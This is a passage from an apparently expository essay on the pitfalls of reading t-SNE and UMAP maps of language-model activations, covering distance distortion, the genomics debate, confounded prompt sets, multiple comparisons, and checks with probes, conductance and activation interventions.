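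The same could happen with Jorgensen's genres. t-SNE might place a story that is half fantasy and half science fiction in one of the two clusters, although its activation lies midway between them. On the map, the model would then appear to sort stories into distinct kinds, when its activations change gradually from one genre to the other. Measuring the distances from a series of mixed stories to each genre in activation space would show whether the change is gradual.

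### Are distances between activations nearly equal?

How much these results matter for activations depends partly on how much the distances between activations vary. If the distances are nearly equal, as in the impostor data, a large gap on the map may correspond to a tiny relative difference in distance, but such exaggeration is less likely when they vary widely.

The closest evidence comes from vectors that language models compute for whole passages. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. Multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to reproduce distances, gave a fuzzy picture without useful structure, which they attribute to the distances being "all similar". t-SNE and UMAP showed many clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. This is encouraging for t-SNE, but it also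 means that the gaps between topics were probably much smaller, relative to the distances between paragraphs, than they looked in the plots.

de Bodt and colleagues give no figure for how similar the distances were, and neither they nor Bergam and colleagues examined the residual stream of a generative model layer by layer. Findings described earlier point in both directions. If activations varied equally along the 8 to 23 dimensions that Mabrok's estimate implies, squared distances would have a standard deviation of 30% to 50% of their mean, instead of the 5% for 768 independent coordinates. But the variance in the OPT-6.7B layer that Holmström and colleagues examined extended over thousands of components, and distances there could be much closer to equal.

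The ratio of the standard deviation of the squared distances to their mean probably differs between models and layers, so it is best to compute it for the activations on the map, which takes a few lines of code. Printing the average distances within and between groups beside the plot would show readers how much of the visible gap exists in activation space.

### The dispute in genomics

Biologists have debated t-SNE plots for longer than interpretability researchers have, and with better data. Single-cell studies routinely use t-SNE or UMAP to display cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that this is "counter-productive" even for exploration.

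They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of the 30 cells. They also found more than 2.5 million small groups in which the cells were all equally far apart. Some of these groups were compact and others widely spaced, but they looked the same on a UMAP map.

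Chari and Pachter used two different correction methods to merge two sets of pancreas cells. In the full space, both methods mixed the cells to a similar extent. On the UMAP maps, the cells looked well mixed with one method and separate with the other. Someone comparing two layers of a language model by eye, to see whether languages mix in its middle layers, could be misled in the same way.

Chari and Pachter's most famous argument uses Picasso, a neural network they trained to arrange cells in any chosen outline while keeping distances as accurate as possible. Its elephant-shaped map preserved average distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They conclude that the shapes on t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary too.

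In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result on the same three data sets but disagreed with Chari and Pachter about what it means. Their two measures both concern distances, which t-SNE doesn't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues added four measures of neighbourhoods and clusters, on which t-SNE and UMAP did much better than the elephant or a PCA plot.

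| Measure on the map | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cells whose type their 10 nearest neighbours predict correctly | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Share of the 10 nearest neighbours that are also nearest in the original data | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types | More than 0.3 higher | |
| Agreement between clusters on the map and cell types (adjusted mutual information) | More than 0.25 higher | |

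This is a convincing answer to the elephant example, because a map that puts cells of the same type together more than 90% of the time is not arbitrary, even if most of the exact neighbours are wrong. When many cells are almost equally near, it matters little which ten are nearest. Researchers likewise reported in an abstract for the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) that neighbour overlap is a poor measure of structure, and that t-SNE and UMAP did well on a graph-based measure while arbitrary shapes did badly.

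But the reply is weaker on false clusters. The cell types in the real data came from clustering the same measurements, so we might expect a method that groups near neighbours to agree with them. Chari and Pachter had already pointed out that common software uses the same neighbour graph for both the clustering and the plot. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and got the same result. This shows that t-SNE can recover real groups, as the theorems also lead us to expect, but not how often it would draw clusters in data without any.

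Lause and colleagues' silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that the original distances suffer from having too many dimensions and may not be worth preserving. Given Bergam and colleagues' theorem, the scores would also be higher if the maps exaggerated the separation. Both explanations can be true, because t-SNE removes a shared constant from the distances whether the constant comes from noise or from differences that matter.

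Chari and Pachter's case also has weak points. They cite a mathematical result that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% takes at least 1,842 dimensions, but that is the worst case, and points that lie in a plane need only two. They also report that a cell's neighbours predict its type less well on the map than in the full data. Lause and colleagues found that the map did as well or better, although the two teams used partly different data sets and numbers of neighbours. Chari and Pachter's stronger argument is that researchers who explore data with these maps must explore the method's behaviour at the same time, without knowing which of the two produced a given pattern.

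The survey by de Bodt and colleagues grew out of a 2024 seminar on these methods. It supports using the maps, but it isn't neutral, since its 21 authors include Kobak and one of UMAP's developers. They compare a map to a microscope, which can expose errors and unexpected groups. In their own work, for instance, maps revealed a cluster of retracted papers among scientific abstracts. They also note that clustering algorithms distort data at least as much, by forcing every point into a category, yet attract less criticism. But they advise against using a two-dimensional map to support any definitive statement about the data, and they say the field still lacks good ways to verify clusters seen on a map.

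The two sides therefore agree that distances on the map are unreliable and that nobody should run further calculations on its coordinates. They disagree about whether the useful leads outnumber the false ones, and neither side counted them. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because their labels usually come from the texts, such as a genre or language chosen beforehand, so agreement between colours and clusters can't result from clustering the same activations twice. They lose this advantage when they read the texts in an unlabelled cluster to decide what to call it.

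### Maps that are stable and wrong

Repeating t-SNE or UMAP with different random seeds is a common check. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, studied how much this check can reveal. They made up to 1,000 UMAP maps of each of 31 data sets, aligned the maps, and measured how far the points moved. Stability varied widely, and on one artificial data set even the number of visible clusters changed between runs.

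When t-SNE maps differ from one another, one suggestion is to plot each point at its median position over many aligned maps. Ellipses can show how much each point moves between maps, and placing several very different maps side by side shows whether whole clusters split or merge.

Artifacts that recur across seeds are more worrying than those that change. Points sampled from a single three-dimensional Gaussian have no clusters, but UMAP showed dense and sparse patches among them, and the patches were nearly the same in every run. The median of 1,000 maps looked almost identical to a single map. A new seed changes the algorithm's random choices but not the data, so the sample's chance irregularities remain. Someone who checked several seeds would become more confident in a pattern that a new sample would not reproduce.

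Nylund and colleagues therefore also disturb the data before each run, by adding random noise or leaving out some of the points. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much loss of quality. More noise, or leaving points out, tended to preserve the overall layout better but damaged the fine detail.

These tests used UMAP with its default settings, so the percentages may not apply to t-SNE maps of activations. Weak noise also changes very little in a space with many dimensions. For 768 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, squared distances between pairs of points have a standard deviation of about 78, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 shifts them at random by only about 5.5. The noise also adds a constant to every squared distance, which does not affect t-SNE. A map could therefore pass this test only because the noise was too weak. A researcher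 should increase the noise until the neighbours start to change, and check whether the clusters persist after the fine detail inside them is lost.

### Scores for single points

A map is usually more accurate in some places than in others, so an average score can hide a badly placed group. Nylund and colleagues describe two earlier methods that score points one at a time. The first, by Jung and colleagues, looks for points whose position on a UMAP map is unstable when the data change slightly. The second, by Liu and colleagues, alters individual input points and measures how the map changes, giving each point a "perturbation" score and a "singularity" score for local and global distortions. Such scores should help with the story that is half fantasy and half science fiction. If a small change to its activation moves it from one cluster to the other, its position is weak evidence that it belongs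 in either.

Simpler scores need no special software, and each detects a different fault:

| Score for each activation | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its nearest neighbours that the map keeps | Points surrounded by the wrong texts | Exaggerated gaps between clusters |
| Movement between runs with different seeds | Positions that depend on the random start | False patterns that appear in every run |
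| Movement after small changes to the activations | Points between clusters that the map assigns to one of them | Separation caused by a fault in the inputs |
| Distance to its nearest neighbours in activation space | Outliers that the map has drawn into a cluster | Clusters that the map has split |

The share of preserved neighbours isn't enough to judge a t-SNE map. The real cells and the impostor data have the same neighbours and the same map, so they get the same score, even though one has much weaker clusters than the other.

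Colouring the map by one of these scores is often more useful than reporting the average score. If a cluster consists mostly of points with badly preserved neighbours, the researcher should list their true neighbours before naming the cluster. For outliers, the score can be the width $\sigma_i$ of the Gaussian that t-SNE fits to each point, because isolated activations get wide Gaussians. Colouring by width would make an outlier visible even when t-SNE has placed it inside a cluster.

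## Confounded inputs and selective viewing

Even an accurate t-SNE map can support a false claim. The groups of texts may differ in something other than the property named in the legend, or the researcher may have drawn hundreds of maps and published the clearest one. Changing the t-SNE settings does not fix either problem.

### A worked example with true and false statements

Two sets of prompts usually differ in several ways. Someone comparing harmful with harmless requests might take the harmful ones from a safety test, where they are phrased as commands, and the harmless ones from a log of users' questions. The activations could then separate by topic, vocabulary, length or final token, and the t-SNE plot might look the same as if they had separated by harmfulness.

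Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the truth of a statement. They first try 150 true sentences from an encyclopedia and 150 false ones that volunteers made up, and the t-SNE plot shows two clusters. This is weak evidence, because the volunteers probably wrote shorter sentences with more everyday words, and the clusters could reflect those differences instead.

Matched pairs remove most of these differences. The researcher takes 150 cities, each in a different country, and writes a true statement for each, such as "Paris is in France." The researcher then shuffles the countries so that every city gets a wrong one, which produces false statements such as "Paris is in Japan." Each city and country appears once in each group, so both groups have the same vocabulary, average length and final token.

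A word-count baseline shows how much of the clustering vocabulary alone could explain. The researcher replaces each activation with a list of how often each word occurs in the statement, then draws a map with the same settings. If the encyclopedia sentences and the volunteers' sentences separate on this map too, the activation clusters are not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

For the matched statements, no weighted sum of word counts can sort true from false. Suppose the shuffle swapped the countries of Paris and Tokyo, and let $w$ be the weight of each word. Then

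$$(w_{\text{Paris}} + w_{\text{France}}) + (w_{\text{Tokyo}} + w_{\text{Japan}}) = (w_{\text{Paris}} + w_{\text{Japan}}) + (w_{\text{Tokyo}} + w_{\text{France}}).$$

The two true statements on the left have the same total score as the two false ones on the right, so they can't both score higher than both false ones.

Matching could make the colours in a t-SNE plot look mixed even if the model represents truth. By word counts, the nearest neighbours of "Paris is in France." are the other statement about Paris and the other statement about France, both false, and activations may follow some of this pattern. The researcher can reduce the problem by subtracting each pair's average activation from both of its members, which removes what the two statements share. If the remaining differences between true and false statements point in a common direction, the colours should separate.

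The third control is a model with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. Attention still mixes information from earlier tokens into the final one, so very different groups of texts can separate without the model having learned anything. This control is lenient because training gives related words similar vectors, so a separation that appears only in the trained model could still be due to topic. Averaging the trained model's initial token vectors over each statement gives a stricter baseline, because the average reflects the similarity between words but not how they combine.

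Even if the matched statements pass all these checks, truth has a rival. "Paris" and "France" often occur together in ordinary text, so the clusters might reflect how familiar the combination is. Adding "not" pulls the two explanations apart:

| Statement | Familiar combination | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | Yes | No |
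| Paris is not in Japan. | No | Yes |

If the model represents truth, "Paris is in France" should group with "Paris is not in Japan". If familiarity matters more, it should group with "Paris is not in France". The word "not" may cause the widest gap on the plot, so the researcher should centre the activations for statements with and without it separately before running t-SNE. Grouping by truth would still be a result only about cities and countries.

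### One neuron, four corpora

A pattern can also be real in one collection of texts and absent from another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and recorded the final-layer activation at the special token that opens each sentence. They then chose a neuron (one of the activation's 768 coordinates) and read the ten sentences from each corpus with the highest values for that neuron.

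In text from the question-and-answer site Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia-based corpus, they began with a date and described a historical event. In a corpus of novels, they showed people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Looking at only one corpus would have given a neat but misleading account of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

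| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced readable patterns as often as neurons did, so a readable pattern doesn't show that a direction is special. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

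Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora. Each corpus formed a separate cluster in a UMAP plot, and a linear classifier could also distinguish them. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region of activation space in each corpus. Nearby sentences tend to be alike, so each region has its own coherent theme. The annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributed, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

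Some patterns held across corpora. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in one corpus and almost none would in all four, so BERT does seem to have some directions with a general meaning. The full analysis covers only the last layer of one model, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same illusion.

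A researcher who names a cluster on a t-SNE map by reading its members may be naming a theme of the corpus. The members are mostly near neighbours, so they will usually have something in common. The main safeguard is to repeat the map with texts from another source. Another is to mix random sets of texts in with the clusters and have someone name them all without knowing which are which. If the random sets also get confident names, the cluster names mean little.

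### Counting the looks

A study of GPT-2 XL might cover 48 layers, three kinds of activation and five perplexities, which makes 720 plots. If each plot had a 1% chance of showing a spurious separation, we would expect about 7 plots to show one. If the plots were also independent, the probability of at least one spurious separation would be $1 - 0.99^{720}$, or about 99.9%.

The plots are far from independent. They all use the same texts, the residual streams of adjacent layers differ only by what one block adds, and the five perplexity settings start from the same distances. The expected number of spurious separations is still 7.2, because expected values add even when events are dependent, but the separations tend to occur together. If the 720 plots consisted of 20 independent groups, each with 36 nearly identical plots, the probability of at least one spurious separation would fall to 18%,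 but when any occurred, an average of about 40 plots would show one.

Because the plots all show the same texts, they are not independent, and a simple correction for multiple tests, which would divide the error rate by 720, is too strict. A separation that persists across ten layers and every perplexity may be a single chance pattern in those texts that appears in all 50 plots, so only new texts can provide independent evidence.

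The count of 720 plots also leaves out many of the comparisons an analyst can make. Trying ten colourings of each plot raises the number to 7,200, and every clump on a single map is another possible discovery. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure*, separate comparisons within one view from comparisons between views. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, connect the problem to Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths. An analyst who draws only one plot can still go wrong if different data would have led them to choose a different plot. Pu and Kay also recall that Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

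In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had participants explore artificial data with a visual analysis tool and report what they found. Because the researchers had generated the data, they could mark each reported insight as true or false, and over 60% were false. That figure can't be applied to t-SNE maps of activations, since it depends on how many real relationships the data contain and on what people count as an insight. But the study shows that sensible-looking findings from visual exploration can be wrong more often than right.

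Zgraggen's thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), illustrates possible remedies for selective viewing with a charity that looks at ten years of random data on whether new donors give again. One year stands out, and the charity credits that year's thank-you gift. Testing the pattern on the same data gives a p-value of 0.028, which looks significant. Correcting for all ten comparisons raises it to 0.306. Collecting new data would also expose the error, though it would require more resources.

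In the experiment, correcting for every comparison worked about as well as testing on a separate data set. This is encouraging when new data are scarce, but the correction needs a full record of what the analyst looked at, including the plots that showed nothing. A plotting script can keep that record automatically by saving every map and its settings. But new prompts are often easy to write, and testing on them doesn't require anyone to remember which plots they viewed.

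Telling people to be careful isn't enough to control false discoveries. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gave participants a task with many comparisons and a financial incentive to be cautious. Participants still controlled false discoveries less well than a formal correction would have, although some ways of displaying uncertainty helped.

### Colours, shuffled labels and line-ups

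Colouring the points in a plot makes a weak grouping easier to see and also suggests an explanation for it. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes a UMAP plot from a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project coloured the points by self-reported race, and critics objected that the apparently clear clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

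A simple precaution is to look at the map in grey first. The researcher outlines any groups, reads some of their texts, writes down what they seem to share, and only then adds the colours. If no groups are visible without colour, the map shows at most that one label is more common in some areas.

Shuffling the labels shows how well they would match the layout by chance. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so the researcher can reassign the colours at random without moving the points. For the 300 statements about cities, a useful score is the average share of a point's ten nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. With shuffled labels, this averages 149/299, or just under 50%. If the real labels score higher than all of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

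The same procedure can correct for picking the best of the 720 plots. The researcher shuffles the labels once, scores all 720 plots with the shuffled labels, and records the best score. After repeating this many times, the researcher compares the best score from the real labels with the best scores from the shuffles. This also accounts for similarity between plots, because each shuffle affects similar plots in similar ways.

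The way labels are shuffled should match how the texts were made. If 300 texts consist of ten variants of each of 30 stories, with one label per story, the variants of a story will be neighbours whatever the label means, so the researcher should give them all the same shuffled label. For matched pairs, the researcher should shuffle the labels within each pair. Shuffling cannot detect a confound. The encyclopedia sentences and the volunteers' sentences would pass the test easily, because their labels do match a difference between the texts.

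Buja and colleagues argued in 2009, as Zgraggen recounts, that making a discovery in a plot is like rejecting a null hypothesis. In their line-up test, the researcher hides the real plot among, say, 19 null plots, which show how the data might look if there were nothing to find. Someone who has never seen the real plot then picks the odd one out. If the real plot is no different from the others, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. Under the same assumption, if five people choose independently, the chance that three or more pick the real plot is about 0.1%.

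The null plots determine what the test can show:

- Copies of the real map with shuffled labels test whether colour and position are related.
- New t-SNE maps of random points with the same mean and covariance as the activations test whether there are clusters at all, beyond what a single stretched cloud would produce.
- Maps made by shuffling each coordinate separately are a poor choice, because this destroys every correlation between coordinates. The real map could then stand out for reasons unrelated to clusters.

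Choosing the null plots also makes the researcher's expectations explicit. Later work cited by Zgraggen found that visual tests can perform about as well as numerical ones under certain protocols. But a line-up doesn't undo earlier selection. If the real plot is the clearest of 720, it has an unfair advantage over 19 null plots that nobody picked for clarity. Using new texts for the real plot avoids this.

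### How researchers use these plots in practice

Published papers often treat such plots as tests without taking these precautions. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), Cashman, Keller and colleagues read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In some, researchers used a plot to form hypotheses, which they then tested by other means. But in the most common workflow, they took the plot itself as confirmation. One team measured honey with an electronic sensor and took separate clusters on a PCA plot as evidence that the sensor could identify the flower the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier for such questions, because it can use all the dimensions rather than just two.

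A third workflow combines the two purposes. Researchers first colour the map by a known property, such as cell type, and check that its values form separate groups. They then recolour it by other variables to look for new relationships. The first step is a good check that the map has captured something, but it doesn't validate patterns found in the second. An activation map that separates languages correctly could still show a spurious pattern for sentiment.

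Cashman and colleagues also found papers that interpreted between-cluster distances that the method doesn't preserve, and papers that ran statistical tests on coordinates from the plot. Many didn't report optional settings such as perplexity, so readers can't rule out that someone chose them to suit the hypothesis. The review covers a small sample, in which PCA was by far the most common method, and excludes computer science, so it doesn't establish how often these problems occur in interpretability research.

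Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, a critique first released in 2025. Of these papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44% of the papers reviewed gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They repeat the usual warnings about distance and density, and also advise against using either method to judge how well labelled classes separate, which many activation plots are meant to show. They say t-SNE can show how much classes mix but exaggerates the distance between them.

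Their recommendation for outliers rests largely on a study of how well people performed the task, and it conflicts with the proof by Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE can't show an extreme outlier as extreme. They also define misuse as a mismatch between method and task, without checking whether the papers reached false conclusions. By that standard, about half the uses of PCA were also misuses.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use these methods. Five had trouble choosing which plot to publish because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five didn't know how to set them properly. Three participants said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

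## Testing what a plot suggests

A cluster of sports stories on a t-SNE map might suggest that the stories form a group in activation space, that the activations contain information about sport, or that the model uses this information when it writes. Each of these claims needs different evidence. Distances between activations can support the claim that the stories form a group, and a probe can support the claim that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Repeating any of these tests on new texts and other models shows how widely the result holds.

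### Measuring groups in activation space

Suppose a researcher has three sports stories (A, B, C) and three fantasy stories (D, E, F). The table gives the distances between their activations at one layer.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 8 | – | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 9 | 10 | – | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| D | 13 | 13 | 13 | – | 8 | 9 |
| E | 13 | 13 | 13 | 8 | – | 12 |
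| F | 13 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 12 | – |

The simplest measure is the share of nearest neighbours with the same label. With two neighbours per story, 11 of the 12 match, or 92%. The exception is F's second neighbour, the sports story C. We would expect 40% by chance, because two of the other five stories share any given story's label. But there are only ten ways to split six stories into two groups of three, so shuffling the labels can't give a p-value below 1 in 10, even for the best possible split, and a real test needs far more texts.

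The silhouette score compares distances within and between groups. Story A's average distance is 8.5 to the other sports stories and 13 to the fantasy stories, so its score is (13 − 8.5)/13 = 0.35. F scores only 0.15, perhaps because it is a fantasy story about a tournament. The average over all six stories is 0.27.

Adding a constant to every squared distance, as in Bergam and colleagues' impostor data, would lower the silhouette score but leave the neighbour share unchanged. Both are worth reporting, since the neighbour share shows whether the groups are real locally and the silhouette score shows how large the gap between them is relative to the distances themselves.

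Both measures need labels. To look for groups without labels or a map, we can link each story to its two nearest neighbours, which gives seven links: AB, AC, BC, CF, DE, DF and EF. The conductance of a set of stories $S$ is

$$\text{Cond}(S) = \frac{\text{links leaving } S}{\text{link ends in } S}.$$

The sports stories have seven link ends, and one link leaves the group, so their conductance is 1/7, or 0.14. The mixed set A, B, D has a conductance of 4/6, or 0.67. No set scores lower than 0.14, so a search for low conductance would recover the two genres without using the labels. K-means, by contrast, returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the data contain none.

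*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used conductance to cluster 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a small language model, rather than by their activations. A token's susceptibility vector has one number per attention head, which measures how the model's loss on that token varies along with its overall loss when the researchers slightly vary the head's weights. The clustering algorithm starts from one token, ranks the others by how easily a random walk along the links reaches them, and cuts the ranking at the point that gives the set above it the lowest conductance. It then removes that set and starts again, rejecting sets whose conductance is too high.

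The search found 510 clusters. Some separated uses of the same token by function, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics. Others grouped different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must" and "should". Gordon and colleagues also drew UMAP maps but call them "purely illustrative", because none of their claims depends on the maps alone. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their members. But a readable theme is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a common way of scoring readability does not separate trained models from random ones.

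For a quick look, a researcher can also skip the clustering. The forum post *How are activations in a transformer clustered together* suggests choosing one activation, listing those closest to it, and reading the inputs that produced them. In its example of a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers, these lists help show which steps select digits and which handle the carry.

### Comparing probes with plots

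Training a probe means finding weights for the activation coordinates so that the probe sorts the training texts accurately by label. With 300 activations in 768 dimensions, such weights almost always exist, even for random labels, so high accuracy on the training texts isn't evidence that the activations encode the labeled property. The researcher has to measure accuracy on texts that weren't used in training.

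A random split of the texts may not be enough. In the example of true and false statements about cities, the four statements about Paris, Tokyo, France and Japan share words, so all four should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, what the probe learned about "Paris" in training could raise or lower its accuracy on the test statements.

Probes can detect a property well before the layer where a t-SNE map shows it. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two simple classifiers, one linear and one with a single hidden layer, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activation at the last token. Accuracy on the held-out 30% of requests passed 95% after the first few layers. On t-SNE maps with a perplexity of 30, a clear boundary appeared only after 8 or 9 layers in most models. In base models, which have had no safety training, the classifiers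 did about as well, but the maps never clearly separated the two kinds of request.

The likely reason is the same as in the artificial example with 768 dimensions, where a shift along one direction was large enough for a classifier to detect but too small to determine which activations were neighbours. Anyone who relied on the maps would conclude that the difference appears several layers later than it does, and might miss it altogether in the base models. But the harmful requests came from published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so the classifiers may have picked up differences in style as well as harmfulness.

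Raja and Vats made the comparison across models in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025). They averaged the final-layer activations for prompts from three tasks (judging sentiment, addition and answering questions) and trained a linear probe to identify the task.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Probe accuracy | Raja and Vats's description of the t-SNE map |
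|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 67% | Partial overlap |
| GPT-2 | 60% | Clusters begin to separate |
| GPT-2 medium | 73% | Well-separated clusters |

Raja and Vats say that probe accuracy improved consistently with size and that clearer clusters went with higher accuracy. Of the two smaller models, GPT-2 had the clearer map but the lower accuracy, which fits neither statement. The difference in accuracy may also be noise. If there were only 30 test prompts, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

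A second set of maps, with four tasks, gives a different ranking. According to the main text, GPT-2 separated the tasks more clearly than GPT-2 medium, but the appendix describes compact, well-separated clusters in DistilGPT2 and some overlap in GPT-2. The perplexities were 3 and 5, low enough that t-SNE can show clusters in noise. The models could have been compared by their shares of same-task neighbours instead of by eye.

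A successful probe shows that the label can be predicted from the activations. The probe may be using a confound, and the later layers may ignore what it reads. It also doesn't show that the model stores the property along a single line. Suppose a model represents a count $t$ by the three numbers

$$(t,\; 20\cos(t/10),\; 20\sin(t/10)).$$

The activations lie on a helix in three dimensions. A probe that reads only the first coordinate predicts the count perfectly, but later layers could be using the other two coordinates.

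In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The probe predicted how many characters the current line of text contained, with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The model nevertheless represented this count along a curve through several dimensions.

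### Repeating the result on other inputs and models

Researchers can test whether a cluster was a chance pattern in one sample by using new texts from the same source. They can use texts from another source to test whether the cluster depends on the corpus, as the apparent meanings of BERT's neurons did. They can also check whether the pattern is an accident of one training run by training a second model from different random weights, and test how general it is with larger models or other model families.

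Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, drew UMAP maps of susceptibilities for a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. They trained it four times with different starting weights and data orderings. All four maps had a similar long shape, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. On one map, they noticed that a group of space characters, those that follow other spaces, had split off from the rest during training. The group stayed separate when they raised UMAP's number of neighbours from 45 to 125. They suggest that the model learns to count spaces, but they can't yet explain how.

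A companion web page, *Interesting examples*, compares such maps for this small model and for Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

| Tokens | Models in which the map shows the group |
|---|---|
| Tab characters | The small model and Pythia-14M, 70M and 160M; more diffuse in 1.4B |
| Multiplication signs in mathematics | All of these, but more diffuse above 70M |
| Double spaces between multiple-choice answers | 160M but not 70M |
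| A large structure made up almost entirely of newlines | 160M but not 70M, which has a simpler cluster of newlines elsewhere |

A group that recurs in five models is unlikely to be an accident of one UMAP run. If a group appears only in Pythia-160M, for example, that model may have learned a distinction that the 70M model lacks, or UMAP may have laid out similar data differently.

Measuring the same sets of tokens in every model avoids this problem. Gordon and colleagues took the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M and computed their conductance from the susceptibilities of larger models, from 31M to 1.4B parameters. The conductance was well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. But when they ran the clustering from scratch on the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. So the tokens in the original clusters still tend to be neighbours in larger models,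 but many of the clusters may no longer be distinct enough for the algorithm to find. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the drop could be due to noisier measurements or to larger models responding to more patterns at once.

The Pythia models all learned from the same text and use the same tokeniser, so a cluster that recurs in all of them may come from regularities in that text. A model family trained on different data would be a stronger test. These results also concern susceptibilities, so they don't establish that activations in the same models would form the same groups.

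### Changing the activations

If a model uses a property, changing the part of the activation that represents it should change the output predictably. Suppose the property is the fantasy genre, $v$ is the direction suspected of representing it, $u$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average activation for a genre.

| Change | New activation | What should happen if the model uses genre |
|---|---|---|
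| Adding | $x + \alpha v$ | A neutral story becomes more like fantasy |
| Removing | $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$ | A fantasy story continues with less fantasy in it |
| Swapping | $x - \mu_{\text{fantasy}} + \mu_{\text{sports}}$ | A fantasy story continues as a sports story |

Researchers should compare each change to the activations with a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance can alter the model's output. They should also check that properties of the output that ought to stay the same, such as grammar, do so.

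A probe's weights are often the wrong vector to add. For example, suppose a model represents genre along (1, 0) and tone along (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads genre without interference from tone has the weights (1, −0.75), since their dot product with the tone vector is 0. But

$$(1, -0.75) = 1.56 \times (1, 0) - 0.94 \times (0.6, 0.8),$$

so adding the probe's weights to an activation would change the tone by more than half as much as the genre. Adding (1, 0) changes only the genre. A difference between two group averages is usually a better estimate of the vector to add, provided that the groups match in everything else.

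Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks goes from a geometric picture to tests of this kind. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width. To continue such text, a model has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Michaud and colleagues had earlier found signs of the same skill in a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. They grouped tokens by how they would change the model's weights in training, and newlines in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 clusters.

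Gurnee and colleagues made test data by removing the newlines from prose texts and rewrapping them at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. They first tried probes and interventions directly, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked. They then used a method that rewrites activations as combinations of many learned features. Ten of these features responded to the number of characters in the line so far, each over its own range.

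The overlapping ranges suggested that the features approximated a smooth curve. To see the curve, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the first three showed a twisting curve like a helix. As with GPT-2's position vectors, a t-SNE map would probably have lost the twist.

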